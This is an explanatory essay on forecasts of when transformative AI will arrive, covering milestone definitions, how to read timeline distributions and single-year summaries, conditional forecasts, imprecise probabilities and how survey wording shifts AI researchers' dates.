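# Dates, Probabilities and Deadlines in Forecasts of Transformative AI

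## What does it mean to forecast when transformative AI will arrive?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change civilisation as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers have been estimating its arrival date for decades, and forecasting groups, online crowds and the heads of AI companies now do so too. People in the field call such an estimate a timeline. Most forecasters spread their probability over many years and leave some for the possibility that transformative AI never arrives, though newspapers tend to print a timeline as a single year.

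A timeline consists of a milestone event, probabilities for when it will happen, and usually some assumptions about what companies and governments do in the meantime. For example, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call it "likely" that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They write for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Their milestone is an AI that can take over a company's research, which could happen before most people notice any change in their lives. "Likely" means a probability above one half but short of certainty. Because of the assumption, the forecast would not be wrong if companies or governments deliberately and substantially slowed development and the milestone wasn't reached in 2027.

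### The milestones

Seven milestones come up often in forecasts of transformative AI. Ajeya Cotra used the first in a 2020 report that estimated how much computing power reaching it would require. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defined the next two for a survey of AI researchers. The next three come from the AI Futures Project, and the last comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs.

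- Transformative AI: AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution.
- High-level machine intelligence: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labour: for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the whole job better and more cheaply than people.
- Automated Coder: an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding.
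- Superhuman AI Researcher: an AI that a company would sooner rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- AGI (artificial general intelligence), in LEAP's sense: a system on the market that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

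Some of these one-line versions abbreviate much more exact tests. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) counts an AI as Top-Expert-Dominating if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States when placed in the present with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so high-level machine intelligence could exist while nearly everyone still had a job.

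Forecast dates for different milestones cannot be compared directly. The starkest example is the survey by Grace and colleagues, whose respondents, taken together, gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task (the first milestone) should also be able to do every job (the second), yet the two dates are almost seventy years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that the wording of the questions caused much of the gap.

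Other differences are easier to explain. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work, which LEAP's AGI leaves out. LEAP's system must be for sale, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher could run inside one company without public knowledge. So a forecast of 2027 for the AI researcher does not necessarily contradict a forecast of 2050 for LEAP's AGI. To tell whether forecasters disagree, one has to compare their dates for similar milestones. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. That milestone requires at least as much ability as LEAP's AGI, although it lacks LEAP's conditions on price and sale. The median LEAP expert's 50% date for AGI is more than twenty years later. Definitions cannot account for a gap that large, so the two groups disagree about how AI will develop.

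Some commentators argue that terms such as AGI are too vague to forecast at all. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord responds with a story about hikers climbing a mountain that rises through the clouds. Haze thickens and later thins around them, and they can never agree on the moment they entered the cloud or left it, but they were certainly inside it for a while and above it afterwards. The concept was also useful before the climb, when they knew to bring a rope for the poor visibility and cameras for the view. Ord concedes that the concept becomes less useful as one gets closer, and that AGI is "already getting a bit misty". His own threshold is the point of civilisational change, for instance when AI has doubled the global rate of technological progress, because people want their plans to produce results before then.

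This seems right for planning, where a year either way rarely matters, but it helps less when somebody has to judge whether a forecast was right. The forecasting platform Metaculus therefore settles its question on "the first general AI system" by written criteria. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another platform, the criteria start with a two-hour conversation in which human judges try to identify the machine. Because the criteria are so specific, a system could pass every test and change very little, or fail one and still change a great deal.

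### Reading a distribution

Forecasters who publish a full probability distribution tend to show a steep rise over the next few years, a peak, and a long tail of later dates. Ord reproduces one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It is a useful example, though it dates from early 2026 and Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier.

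Kokotajlo gave 2028 more probability than any other single year, which makes it the mode of his forecast. He gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, though a reader could easily mistake the mode for the date he expected.

Adding up the probability from left to right turns the hump into a cumulative curve. Its height at any date is the chance that the milestone has happened by then, so it never falls. Forethought's essay splits Kokotajlo's probability by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The cumulative curve is therefore at 28% in January 2029, 63% in January 2033 and 76% in January 2037. It crosses 50% in 2030, the median date. It crosses 10% in 2027 and 90% sometime after 2050. Kokotajlo gives an 80% chance that the true date falls between those two crossings, a range called the 80% interval.

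The mean is the average of all the dates, each weighted by its probability. Forecasters seldom quote it because it is so sensitive to the latest dates. If the last tenth of Kokotajlo's probability sat around 2070, his mean would be roughly 2036. Moving that tenth to around 2150 would push the mean to roughly 2044, without changing the curve up to 2050 or the median of 2030. A forecaster who gives any probability to "never" has no mean date, since there is no year to put into the average, but still has a median as long as "never" gets less than half.

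Other people's curves have a similar shape but different widths. Ord's has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from three years ahead to a hundred. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for automated coding had its 10% point in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90% point in 2085. Both intervals extend many times further after the median than before it, which the median alone doesn't show.

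### Who makes the forecasts

Surveys of researchers draw on the most specialists. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues the year before. Each respondent gave three pairs of year and probability for a milestone. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves to produce the survey's forecast. The respondents know the technology well, but Grace and colleagues point out that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The AI Futures Project doubts that most of them have thought much about AGI timelines. The survey is also three years old, which is a long time in this field.

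A standing panel questions the same people repeatedly, so a change in its answer is less likely to come from a change in who answered. LEAP's members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events such as elections and wars. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale for the second time in nine months. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, and about three-quarters of them stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

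Crowd platforms let anyone forecast and revise at any time. About 1,900 people have entered dates for the general AI question on Metaculus. Crowds react quickly, but their forecasts don't always form one coherent distribution. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects forecasts from Metaculus and from Manifold, where users bet play money. In June 2026 these forecasts put the chance of AGI at 32% before 2028, 55% before 2030, 72% before 2035 and 83% before 2045. These figures imply a median in 2029, but the chance fell from 80% before 2039 to 78% before 2040, which no single forecaster could coherently believe. Such dips occur because each date is a separate question with its own crowd.

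Quantitative models start from a measured trend. The simplest in the AI Futures Project's review extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing about 4.1-fold annually. Six more years of that growth would bring it to $100 trillion, around the size of the world economy. Cotra compared the computing power available for training AI with an estimate of what it would take to train a human brain. The project's own model starts with the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a coding task AI can handle, based on the hours of human work it would take. The model then adds AI's help with AI research and runs many simulations with different settings to produce a distribution.

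A model lets critics see which guess most affects its forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that one setting in the AI Futures model, which governs whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The modellers know about this weakness, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They also adjust the model's output before presenting it as their own view. In 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030, and he added about a year and a half to account for mistakes and limits that the model might have missed.

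Company leaders make the forecasts that most people hear. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". Leaders see systems that the public has not, and they also raise money on what those systems may become, but that incentive is not enough reason to dismiss their forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the eighteen months to October 2026. Leaders were only a little too optimistic, while superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Those forecasts covered near-term progress, though, so their accuracy is weaker evidence about forecasts of a milestone that nobody has yet seen.

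### Forecasts current in December 2026

Some forecasts in the table include a probability, and others give only a date or a range of dates. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, gave a span of years without a probability. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports it as AGI within two to three years, and 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces it to an interview in The Wall Street Journal Magazine. His co-founder Shane Legg has put the probability of human-level AGI by 2028 at 50% since 2001, according to the AI Futures Project. A headline can be vaguer than either forecast. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports experts as saying that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year", which is consistent with either a 5% or a 50% chance of arrival in 2027.

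LEAP's date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Multiplying LEAP's probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the panel's overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since the median date and the median probability may come from different experts. The figures for Legg, LEAP and Metaculus also predate the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast in November.

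| Who and when | Milestone | Statistic | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | "Likely" in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Shane Legg, in AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Human-level AGI | 50% chance by 2028 | None reported |
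| Demis Hassabis, in Kanchwala, October 2026 | AGI: human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Two to three years; no probability | None reported |
| LEAP experts, in Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI in LEAP's sense | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, in Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI in LEAP's sense | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
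| Metaculus crowd, between July and October 2026 | First general AI system, publicly announced | Median November 2030; middle half from March 2028 to October 2036 | None stated |

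## What is lost when a forecast is reduced to one year?

A year quoted from a timeline might be the mode, the median or the mean, and these can be many years apart. Calculating all three for one simple forecast is the easiest way to see the difference.

### The six-year example

A hypothetical forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving within six years. In her forecast, the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve, here with a standard deviation, or sigma, of 1. The waiting time in years is T = 6 × e^Z, where Z is a random draw from the standard bell curve and e is about 2.72. This distribution has the steep rise and long tail of real forecasts. It also treats errors as ratios, so the milestone has a 24% chance of taking less than three years (half the median) and the same chance of taking more than twelve (double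 the median).

The chance of arrival within t years is Φ(ln(t/6)), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. The usual summary figures can all be calculated from this formula.

- The median is 6 years, because ln(6/6) is 0 and half of the bell curve lies below 0.
- The mode is 6/e, or 2.2 years. The probability density at t is the height of the bell curve at ln(t/6), divided by t, and it peaks where ln(t/6) = −1. Only 16% of the bell curve lies below −1, so the forecaster sees just a 16% chance of arrival by the most likely moment.
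- The mean is 6 × e^½, or 9.9 years. It exceeds the median because the milestone can arrive at most six years before the median but decades after it.
- The 80% interval runs from 1.7 to 21.6 years. The middle 80% of the bell curve lies between −1.28 and 1.28, and these endpoints are 6 × e^−1.28 and 6 × e^1.28.

The forecaster could therefore quote two years (the mode), six years (the median) or ten years (the mean), and each would correctly summarize the same belief. She thinks the milestone has a 16% chance of arriving within two years, 50% within six and 69% within ten. A listener who doesn't know which statistic she used can't tell whether she expects the milestone to have happened by the date she quotes.

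Saying that the figure is a median only partly solves the problem. Someone who hears "a median of six years" may well picture five to seven years, but the forecaster gives that range only a 13% chance. She gives no twelve-month period more than an 11% chance of containing the arrival, and the most likely one starts a little under two years from now.

Now suppose she adds a 20% chance that the milestone never arrives and changes nothing else. The chance of arrival within t years becomes 0.8 × Φ(ln(t/6)), which reaches 50% when Φ is 0.625, at about 8.3 years. The mode stays at 2.2 years, but the chance of arrival by then drops to 13%. Because the curve levels off at 80%, there is no date by which arrival is 90% likely. The 80% interval starts at 1.9 years and has no upper limit, and the mean is undefined. If she still quoted six years, she would be describing only the cases in which the milestone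 arrives.

### A real forecast with the same features

Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI gives more probability to the years around its mode than the invented forecaster's does. But it also implies that this AI will probably arrive after the modal year, and its interval is also very lopsided.

| | Six-year example | Six-year example with 20% "never" | Kokotajlo in early 2026, in Forethought |
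|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.2 years | 2.2 years | 2028 |
| Chance of arrival by the mode | 16% | 13% | 27% |
| Median | 6 years | 8.3 years | 2030 |
| 80% interval | 1.7 to 21.6 years | From 1.9 years, with no end | 2027 to after 2050 |

Kokotajlo no longer holds this forecast, but it is still a good example of how little a reader learns from one number. It gave a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029, whereas in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 35–65%.

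In Forethought's essay, Toby Ord discusses Kokotajlo's probability distribution for the arrival of transformative AI. Ord finds the median, four years ahead, more informative than the mode, but it is still an unremarkable point on the curve. He thinks almost everyone who heard "four years" would understand something like three to five, and would miss the 10% chance of arrival within about a year and the 10% chance of a wait longer than 25 years. He imagines a smart policymaker who finally grasps the distribution and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea, since arrival could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one-in-five chance of falling outside even that range. Ord calls this a pretty good summary, but admits that it undersells the information in the curve. It seems to undersell it quite a lot, because Kokotajlo gave a 63% chance of arrival before January 2033, and plenty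 of forecasters would have given far less.

Ord also suspects that many disagreements about timelines come from people describing different parts of the same curve. The forecaster in the six-year example could say that transformation has a 24% chance of arriving within three years, or that it is more likely to take over ten years (30%) than under three. Both statements are consistent with her forecast, though they sound as if they came from people who disagree.

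Quoting medians can also exaggerate a real disagreement. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but Ord points out that their distributions had similar shapes and overlapped a good deal. If a second forecaster had a median of eighteen years and the same sigma as the forecaster in the six-year example, their distributions would share 58% of their probability. If the milestone had not been reached three years from now, that would not count much against either forecast.

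A median can also stay the same while the rest of the forecast changes, so a reader who follows only the median would miss the change. AI Futures Project reported that in December 2025 Kokotajlo kept his model's median but moved probability towards both ends. He put the chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 at 9%, and the chance of no AGI by 2050 at 6%.

### Median settings do not always give the median date

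A date that comes from a model needs one more check, because it may not be a statistic of any distribution. In a model such as the AI Futures Project's, the median forecast is the median date across many simulations, each of which draws a value for every parameter from the range the forecaster considers plausible. A shortcut is to set every parameter to its median and run the model once. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists this "arrival date with median parameters" separately and warns that it can differ significantly from the median of the simulations.

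Suppose, for example, that AI must first automate coding and then advance from there to matching top experts at everything. The two stages take independent, lognormally distributed times, each with a median of three years and a sigma of 1. A single run with both stages set to their medians gives six years. Repeated simulations give a median of about 7.3 years, and only 39% of them finish within six. The simulated median is higher because a stage can finish at most three years early but can run a decade late, so one slow stage often cancels out a fast one.

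The difference can also go the other way. Suppose either of two independent lines of research could reach the milestone, each with a median of six years and a sigma of 1. Setting both to their medians again gives six years. But the milestone arrives as soon as one line succeeds, so the median of the simulations is about 3.5 years.

Some settings have no middle value. The model published with *AI 2027* could assume either that the length of coding task AI can handle doubles at a steady pace or that each doubling takes less time than the last. When the AI Futures Project set everything else to its median, the model's date for a superhuman coder was September 2028 with steady growth and January 2027 with accelerating growth. A single run has to use one assumption, but a set of simulations can use each in proportion to how likely the forecaster thinks it is.

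In practice, allowing for uncertainty may change the date only slightly. The simplest extrapolation that Lifland and colleagues made in November 2026 put the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty about the settings. One trajectory is also easier to explain than thousands. For that reason, the project used median settings when it compared its old and new models in December 2025, and the new model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2031.

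Comparing a single-year forecast with a different statistic can mislead readers. AI Futures Project says that The Guardian, The Independent and other newspapers compared the new model's date under median settings with the most likely year in the old forecast. The settings were Lifland's, though the articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. Both men had moved their forecasts later, but the comparison could not show by how much.

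### Forecasts that depend on an assumption

A conditional forecast gives the chance of arrival by some date if a stated assumption holds. Turning it into an overall forecast also requires the probability that the assumption holds and the chance of arrival by that date if it fails. The overall chance is the average of the two conditional chances, weighted by how likely the assumption is to hold or fail.

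LEAP's date of 2050 is simpler to adjust because the forecast assumes AGI before 2100. If that assumption fails, AGI cannot arrive by 2050 either, so the second part of the sum is zero and one can multiply LEAP's probabilities by 80%, the probability given to the assumption.

The panel's overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. That is when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. The same step moved the median in the six-year example from 6 years to 8.3. The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and 62.5% is halfway between them. A straight line between the two dates reaches 62.5% in 2057, and a curve that flattens as it rises would reach it a year or so sooner. The overall chance does not reach 90% at any date before 2100.

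The remaining 20% includes AGI that arrives in the twenty-second century, so it is not quite a probability of "never". The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether, and when, more than half of LEAP's members would agree that AGI exists, so the 20% also covers a world in which AGI exists but most of the panel does not agree that it does. For the same reason, the panel's dates could be some time after the first system that meets the definition.

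The error from multiplying the panel's medians depends on how the experts' answers to the two questions are paired. Suppose three experts put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 99%, 80% and 50%. Their probabilities that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 at all, are 90%, 50% and 20%, though not necessarily in the same order. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. If the expert most confident in AGI also expects it soonest, and the least confident expects it latest, the overall probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 89%, 40% and 10%, and their median matches the product. But if the experts who said 99%, 80% and 50% gave 20%, 90% and 50% respectively for the second question, the overall probabilities are 20%, 72% and 25%, and the median is 25%. In the real panel, the more confident experts probably also expect AGI sooner, which would keep the error small, but confirming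 this would require the individual answers.

The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A slowdown would probably delay advanced AI rather than prevent it, so advanced AI could still arrive before 2028 despite one. Multiplying a 50% chance of arrival before 2028 by the probability of no slowdown would be correct only if every slowdown, even one of a month, pushed arrival past the end of 2027.

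The assumption has changed over time. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) excluded large catastrophes such as a pandemic or nuclear war, slowdowns imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and serious disruption to supply chains. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues admitted that the project had been unclear about this since then. Its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. The team decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. The November wording is a little looser, since it excludes only a "substantial" slowdown and gives no threshold.

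The project made the change because it considered a forecast of this kind more informative than one that tries to account for every possible degree of slowdown. That seems right for a government deciding whether to slow AI down. It needs to know what will happen if it does nothing, and a forecast that already included a guess about the government's decision would be hard to use. An overall forecast, which allows for slowdowns, matters more to a person or company with no influence over that decision. If they read the project's dates as an overall forecast, those dates will be too early.

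Allowing for deliberate pacing moves the AI Futures Project's median dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) back by seven to nine months, according to *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, a December 2026 post by Oscar. The post uses forecasts from a Swift Centre panel commissioned by a company called Macroscopic Ventures. The panel estimated the chances of delays of at least one, six, twelve and twenty-four months, caused either by the US government or by any deliberate pacing, including voluntary restraint by companies. It put the chance of a delay of a year or more from any deliberate pacing at 19%. Oscar started from the arrival distributions that the AI Futures Project's model had produced in August, shifted them to match each author's November figures, and added a random delay drawn from the panel's pooled forecast. The AI Futures Project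 has not endorsed his calculation.

The medians moved by more than the pooled forecast's median delay of about four months. As in the two-stage model, the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians. The mean delay was about eight months, because a few long delays pull up the average. When the arrival date is uncertain by years and the delay mostly by months, adding the delay shifts the median by roughly the mean delay.

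Reporting only an eight-month shift in the median can also leave out a larger change in the probability of arrival by a particular date, which might be the change that matters most. Oscar gives the example of someone whose probability that TED-AI has not arrived by the end of 2028 rises from 20% to 40% once they account for pacing.

The calculation probably errs in assuming that pacing is equally likely whether AI is close or far away. Oscar expects longer timelines to make pacing more likely, because governments would have more time to understand the situation and pass laws, though he notes that very rapid progress could also frighten them into acting. The panel's answers fit his guess. Four forecasters put the chance that the US government imposes a delay of at least one month at 25–30%, and four put it at 55–70%. The lower group tended to have the shortest timelines. If longer timelines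 do make pacing more likely, the early part of the distribution should shift later by less than the calculation suggests, and the late part by more.

The pooled figure also hides wide disagreements. The forecasters differed about how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and about the prospects of a deal between the two countries. As a result, their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would turn into a two-year delay ranged from 17% to 80%. They disagreed less about short delays, and some thought that existing voluntary measures might already have caused a one-month delay.

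### Can a full distribution be too precise?

So far the remedy for a misleading year has been to give more numbers, but some philosophers and forecasters think this creates another problem. The forecaster in the six-year example has a very wide 80% interval, but she also commits herself to a 50% chance within six years and a 70% chance within ten. She may not be able to explain why she chose those figures over 40% and 60%.

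Forecasters often reach such figures by intuition. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead's version of the AI Futures model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He gave reasons for lowering them, such as influences the model might have missed, but those reasons don't determine by how much. The project behind the model described only some of its settings as grounded in data and the rest as intuitive guesses. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer to their earlier forecast acknowledging that it relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

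Some evidence suggests that the resulting distributions can be too narrow. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues used a METR report to estimate that AI was speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. One such surprise doesn't prove much, since a well-calibrated forecaster should expect one in about every twenty-five such questions, and METR's estimate was uncertain. But Lifland and colleagues took it as a sign that something in the model was wrong.

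In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that a precise probability is arbitrary when many considerations conflict and nothing in the evidence favours one way of weighing them over another. It can then be rational, he argues, to suspend judgement, which he represents with a set of distributions instead of one. In the six-year example, the forecaster might accept every lognormal curve with a median between four and ten years and a sigma of 1. Her probability of arrival within six years would then run from 30% to 66%, and she would decline to pick a figure inside that range.

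Suspending judgement is different from having a wide 80% interval, which still comes from a single distribution with an exact probability for every date. It is also different from having a probability of exactly 50%, which any further evidence in favour, however slight, should push higher. Slight evidence need not lead someone who has suspended judgement to favour one side. DiGiovanni's example is a person who can't tell whether pausing AI development would make a catastrophe more or less likely. An open letter in favour of a pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. The new signatures are evidence for a pause, but they don't oblige that person to conclude that it would help.

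In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, the philosopher Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational agent has exact probabilities even when the evidence is vague. His argument is a variant of the Dutch book, in which someone's beliefs lead them to handle a series of bets badly. In the six-year example, suppose one bet pays $15 if the milestone arrives within six years and costs $10 if it doesn't. A second bet, offered afterwards, pays $15 if the milestone doesn't arrive in that time and costs $10 if it does. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. The first bet is worth taking if the probability of arrival is above 40%, and the second if it is below 60%, so a person with any exact probability will accept at least one. But a forecaster whose probabilities run from 30% to 66% can't say that either bet is favourable. Under the rule DiGiovanni discusses, one action is preferable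 to another only if it does better under every distribution in the set, so she may refuse both bets and forgo a certain gain.

She has a fairly good answer. If she knows that both bets are coming, she can treat them as a package, which wins $5 under every distribution in her set. DiGiovanni argues more generally that arguments from betting place only weak limits on what a person may believe. In an exchange with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, DiGiovanni takes him to hold that precise numbers best represent someone's beliefs, even if calculating with them is often a poor way to make decisions. DiGiovanni replies that any exact number would still be arbitrary given the evidence people have, whether or not the calculations work well in practice.

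Defenders of exact probabilities can also point out that geopolitical forecasters who distinguish a 60% chance from a 70% chance have done well. DiGiovanni thinks this leaves open how precise one should be, especially in a new field with different difficulties. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, and forecasters get little feedback on their distributions before then. This is a reason to trust their finer distinctions less, but it doesn't show that they are uninformative.

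In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander defends using probabilities for events that can't be repeated, such as a landing on Mars before 2050, against the stronger objection that such probabilities make no sense. DiGiovanni quotes him as saying that "imperfect information still beats zero information" and agrees with that point. He wants forecasters to keep measuring their uncertainty, but no more finely than their evidence allows.

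Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, narrows the dispute to how much imprecision to accept. Nearly everyone accepts some, since most people would find it silly if a friend put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Timeline forecasts can look just as oddly precise. The AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's January 2026 median as 2030.95 because it needed to plot "December 2030" on a graph. Where an old forecast gave only a year, the project assumed the middle of that year, so the decimals shouldn't be read as knowledge of the month.

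The worry about precision seems justified for decimals, and probably for differences of a few percentage points, but it is a poor reason to go back to quoting one year. A single year is more precise than any of the distributions and leaves out the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project defends modelling on the grounds that it lets other people see and change the guesses, which is easier with a distribution than with a date.

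Imprecise forecasts can also support firm statements. Across the curves with medians between four and ten years, the chance of arrival within three years is between 11% and 39%, and the chance that arrival takes more than twenty years is between 5% and 24%. A forecaster who can't choose among those curves can still conclude that both outcomes are unlikely but not negligible.

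## How do the wording of a question and the pooling of answers change the date?

A survey combines the answers of hundreds or thousands of people into one curve, and both the wording of the questions and the method of combining answers affect the date at which that curve reaches 50%. The best-documented case is the 2023 survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran for AI Impacts, a research project she leads. Its dates are now mostly of historical interest, but it randomly assigned people different versions of the same question, so it still shows how much the method matters.

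### Naming the year or naming the probability

Half of the respondents got fixed-years questions. For high-level machine intelligence, they estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half got fixed-probabilities questions and estimated how many years it would take for that chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both formats give three points on the same cumulative curve, so a person with a settled curve in mind should give compatible answers to either. Yet Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date was 34 years away for the fixed-years group and 17 years away for the fixed-probabilities group.

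The difference appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and listed the median answer to each question.

| Fixed-years question | Median answer | Fixed-probabilities question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | Years until a 10% chance | 5 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | Years until a 50% chance | 20 |
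| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Years until a 90% chance | 50 |

The wording has the same effect on narrower milestones. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier.

The 2016 and 2022 surveys found the effect too. Grace and colleagues offer no explanation for it and do not know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Combining the estimates of 17 and 34 years this way produced a single date of 2047, 24 years away at the time.

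Psychologists have studied two biases that might be involved. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, compared people who produced an interval for an unknown quantity with people who judged how likely a given interval was to contain it. The first group made their intervals much too narrow, while the second group showed almost no such overconfidence. A fixed-probabilities question is close to the first task, because the 10% and 90% dates are the ends of an 80% interval.

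Overconfidence could explain why the fixed-probabilities group reached 90% after only 50 years. But an interval that is too narrow should start too late as well as end too early, and this group's 10% date was earlier than the other group's (5 years against 10). Something else must have shifted the whole curve earlier.

The other bias is that people don't raise a probability enough when the deadline is extended. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe an experiment in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers asked forecasters how likely the Assad regime in Syria was to fall. Ordinary forecasters put the chance at 40% within three months and 41% within six. Superforecasters said 15% and 24%. If the risk had been the same in each three-month period, a 40% chance over three months would have implied 64% over six (1 − 0.6²), and a 15% chance would have implied 28%.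 The superforecasters therefore adjusted almost enough, while the ordinary forecasters hardly adjusted at all.

AI researchers do not obviously make this mistake. At a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance within 10 years would imply 19% within 20 and 34% within 40, and the median answers in the fixed-years group rose faster than that. However, each respondent saw all three horizons, which probably encouraged them to spread their answers out. Giving each person only one deadline would be a stricter test, since a forecaster with only a vague sense that AI is "fairly unlikely soon" might then give about the same probability for 10 years as for 20.

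The format of an answer can matter even more when the probability is small. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of events such as being struck by lightning. The format probably has less effect on probabilities near the middle of the scale, but it may also affect the small probabilities given for early dates, such as the chance that transformative AI arrives next year.

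### Every task or every occupation

The 69-year gap between the tasks date (2047) and the occupations date (2116) is larger than the gap between the two formats. Grace and colleagues report that the gap between tasks and occupations exceeded sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, the median answers for full automation of labour were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%.

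Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations without settling on one. The simplest is that only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the occupations date might reflect the chance of a war or other collapse.

That chance would have to be very high. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that all tasks would be automatable within 40 years and a 10% chance that all occupations would be within 50. If occupations were as easy to automate as tasks and the questions differed only in the assumption, respondents would have to think that science had at most a 20% chance of escaping major disruption, since 0.2 × 50% is 10%. The calculation is rough because different people answered the two questions, but it suggests that disruption accounts for a small part of the gap.

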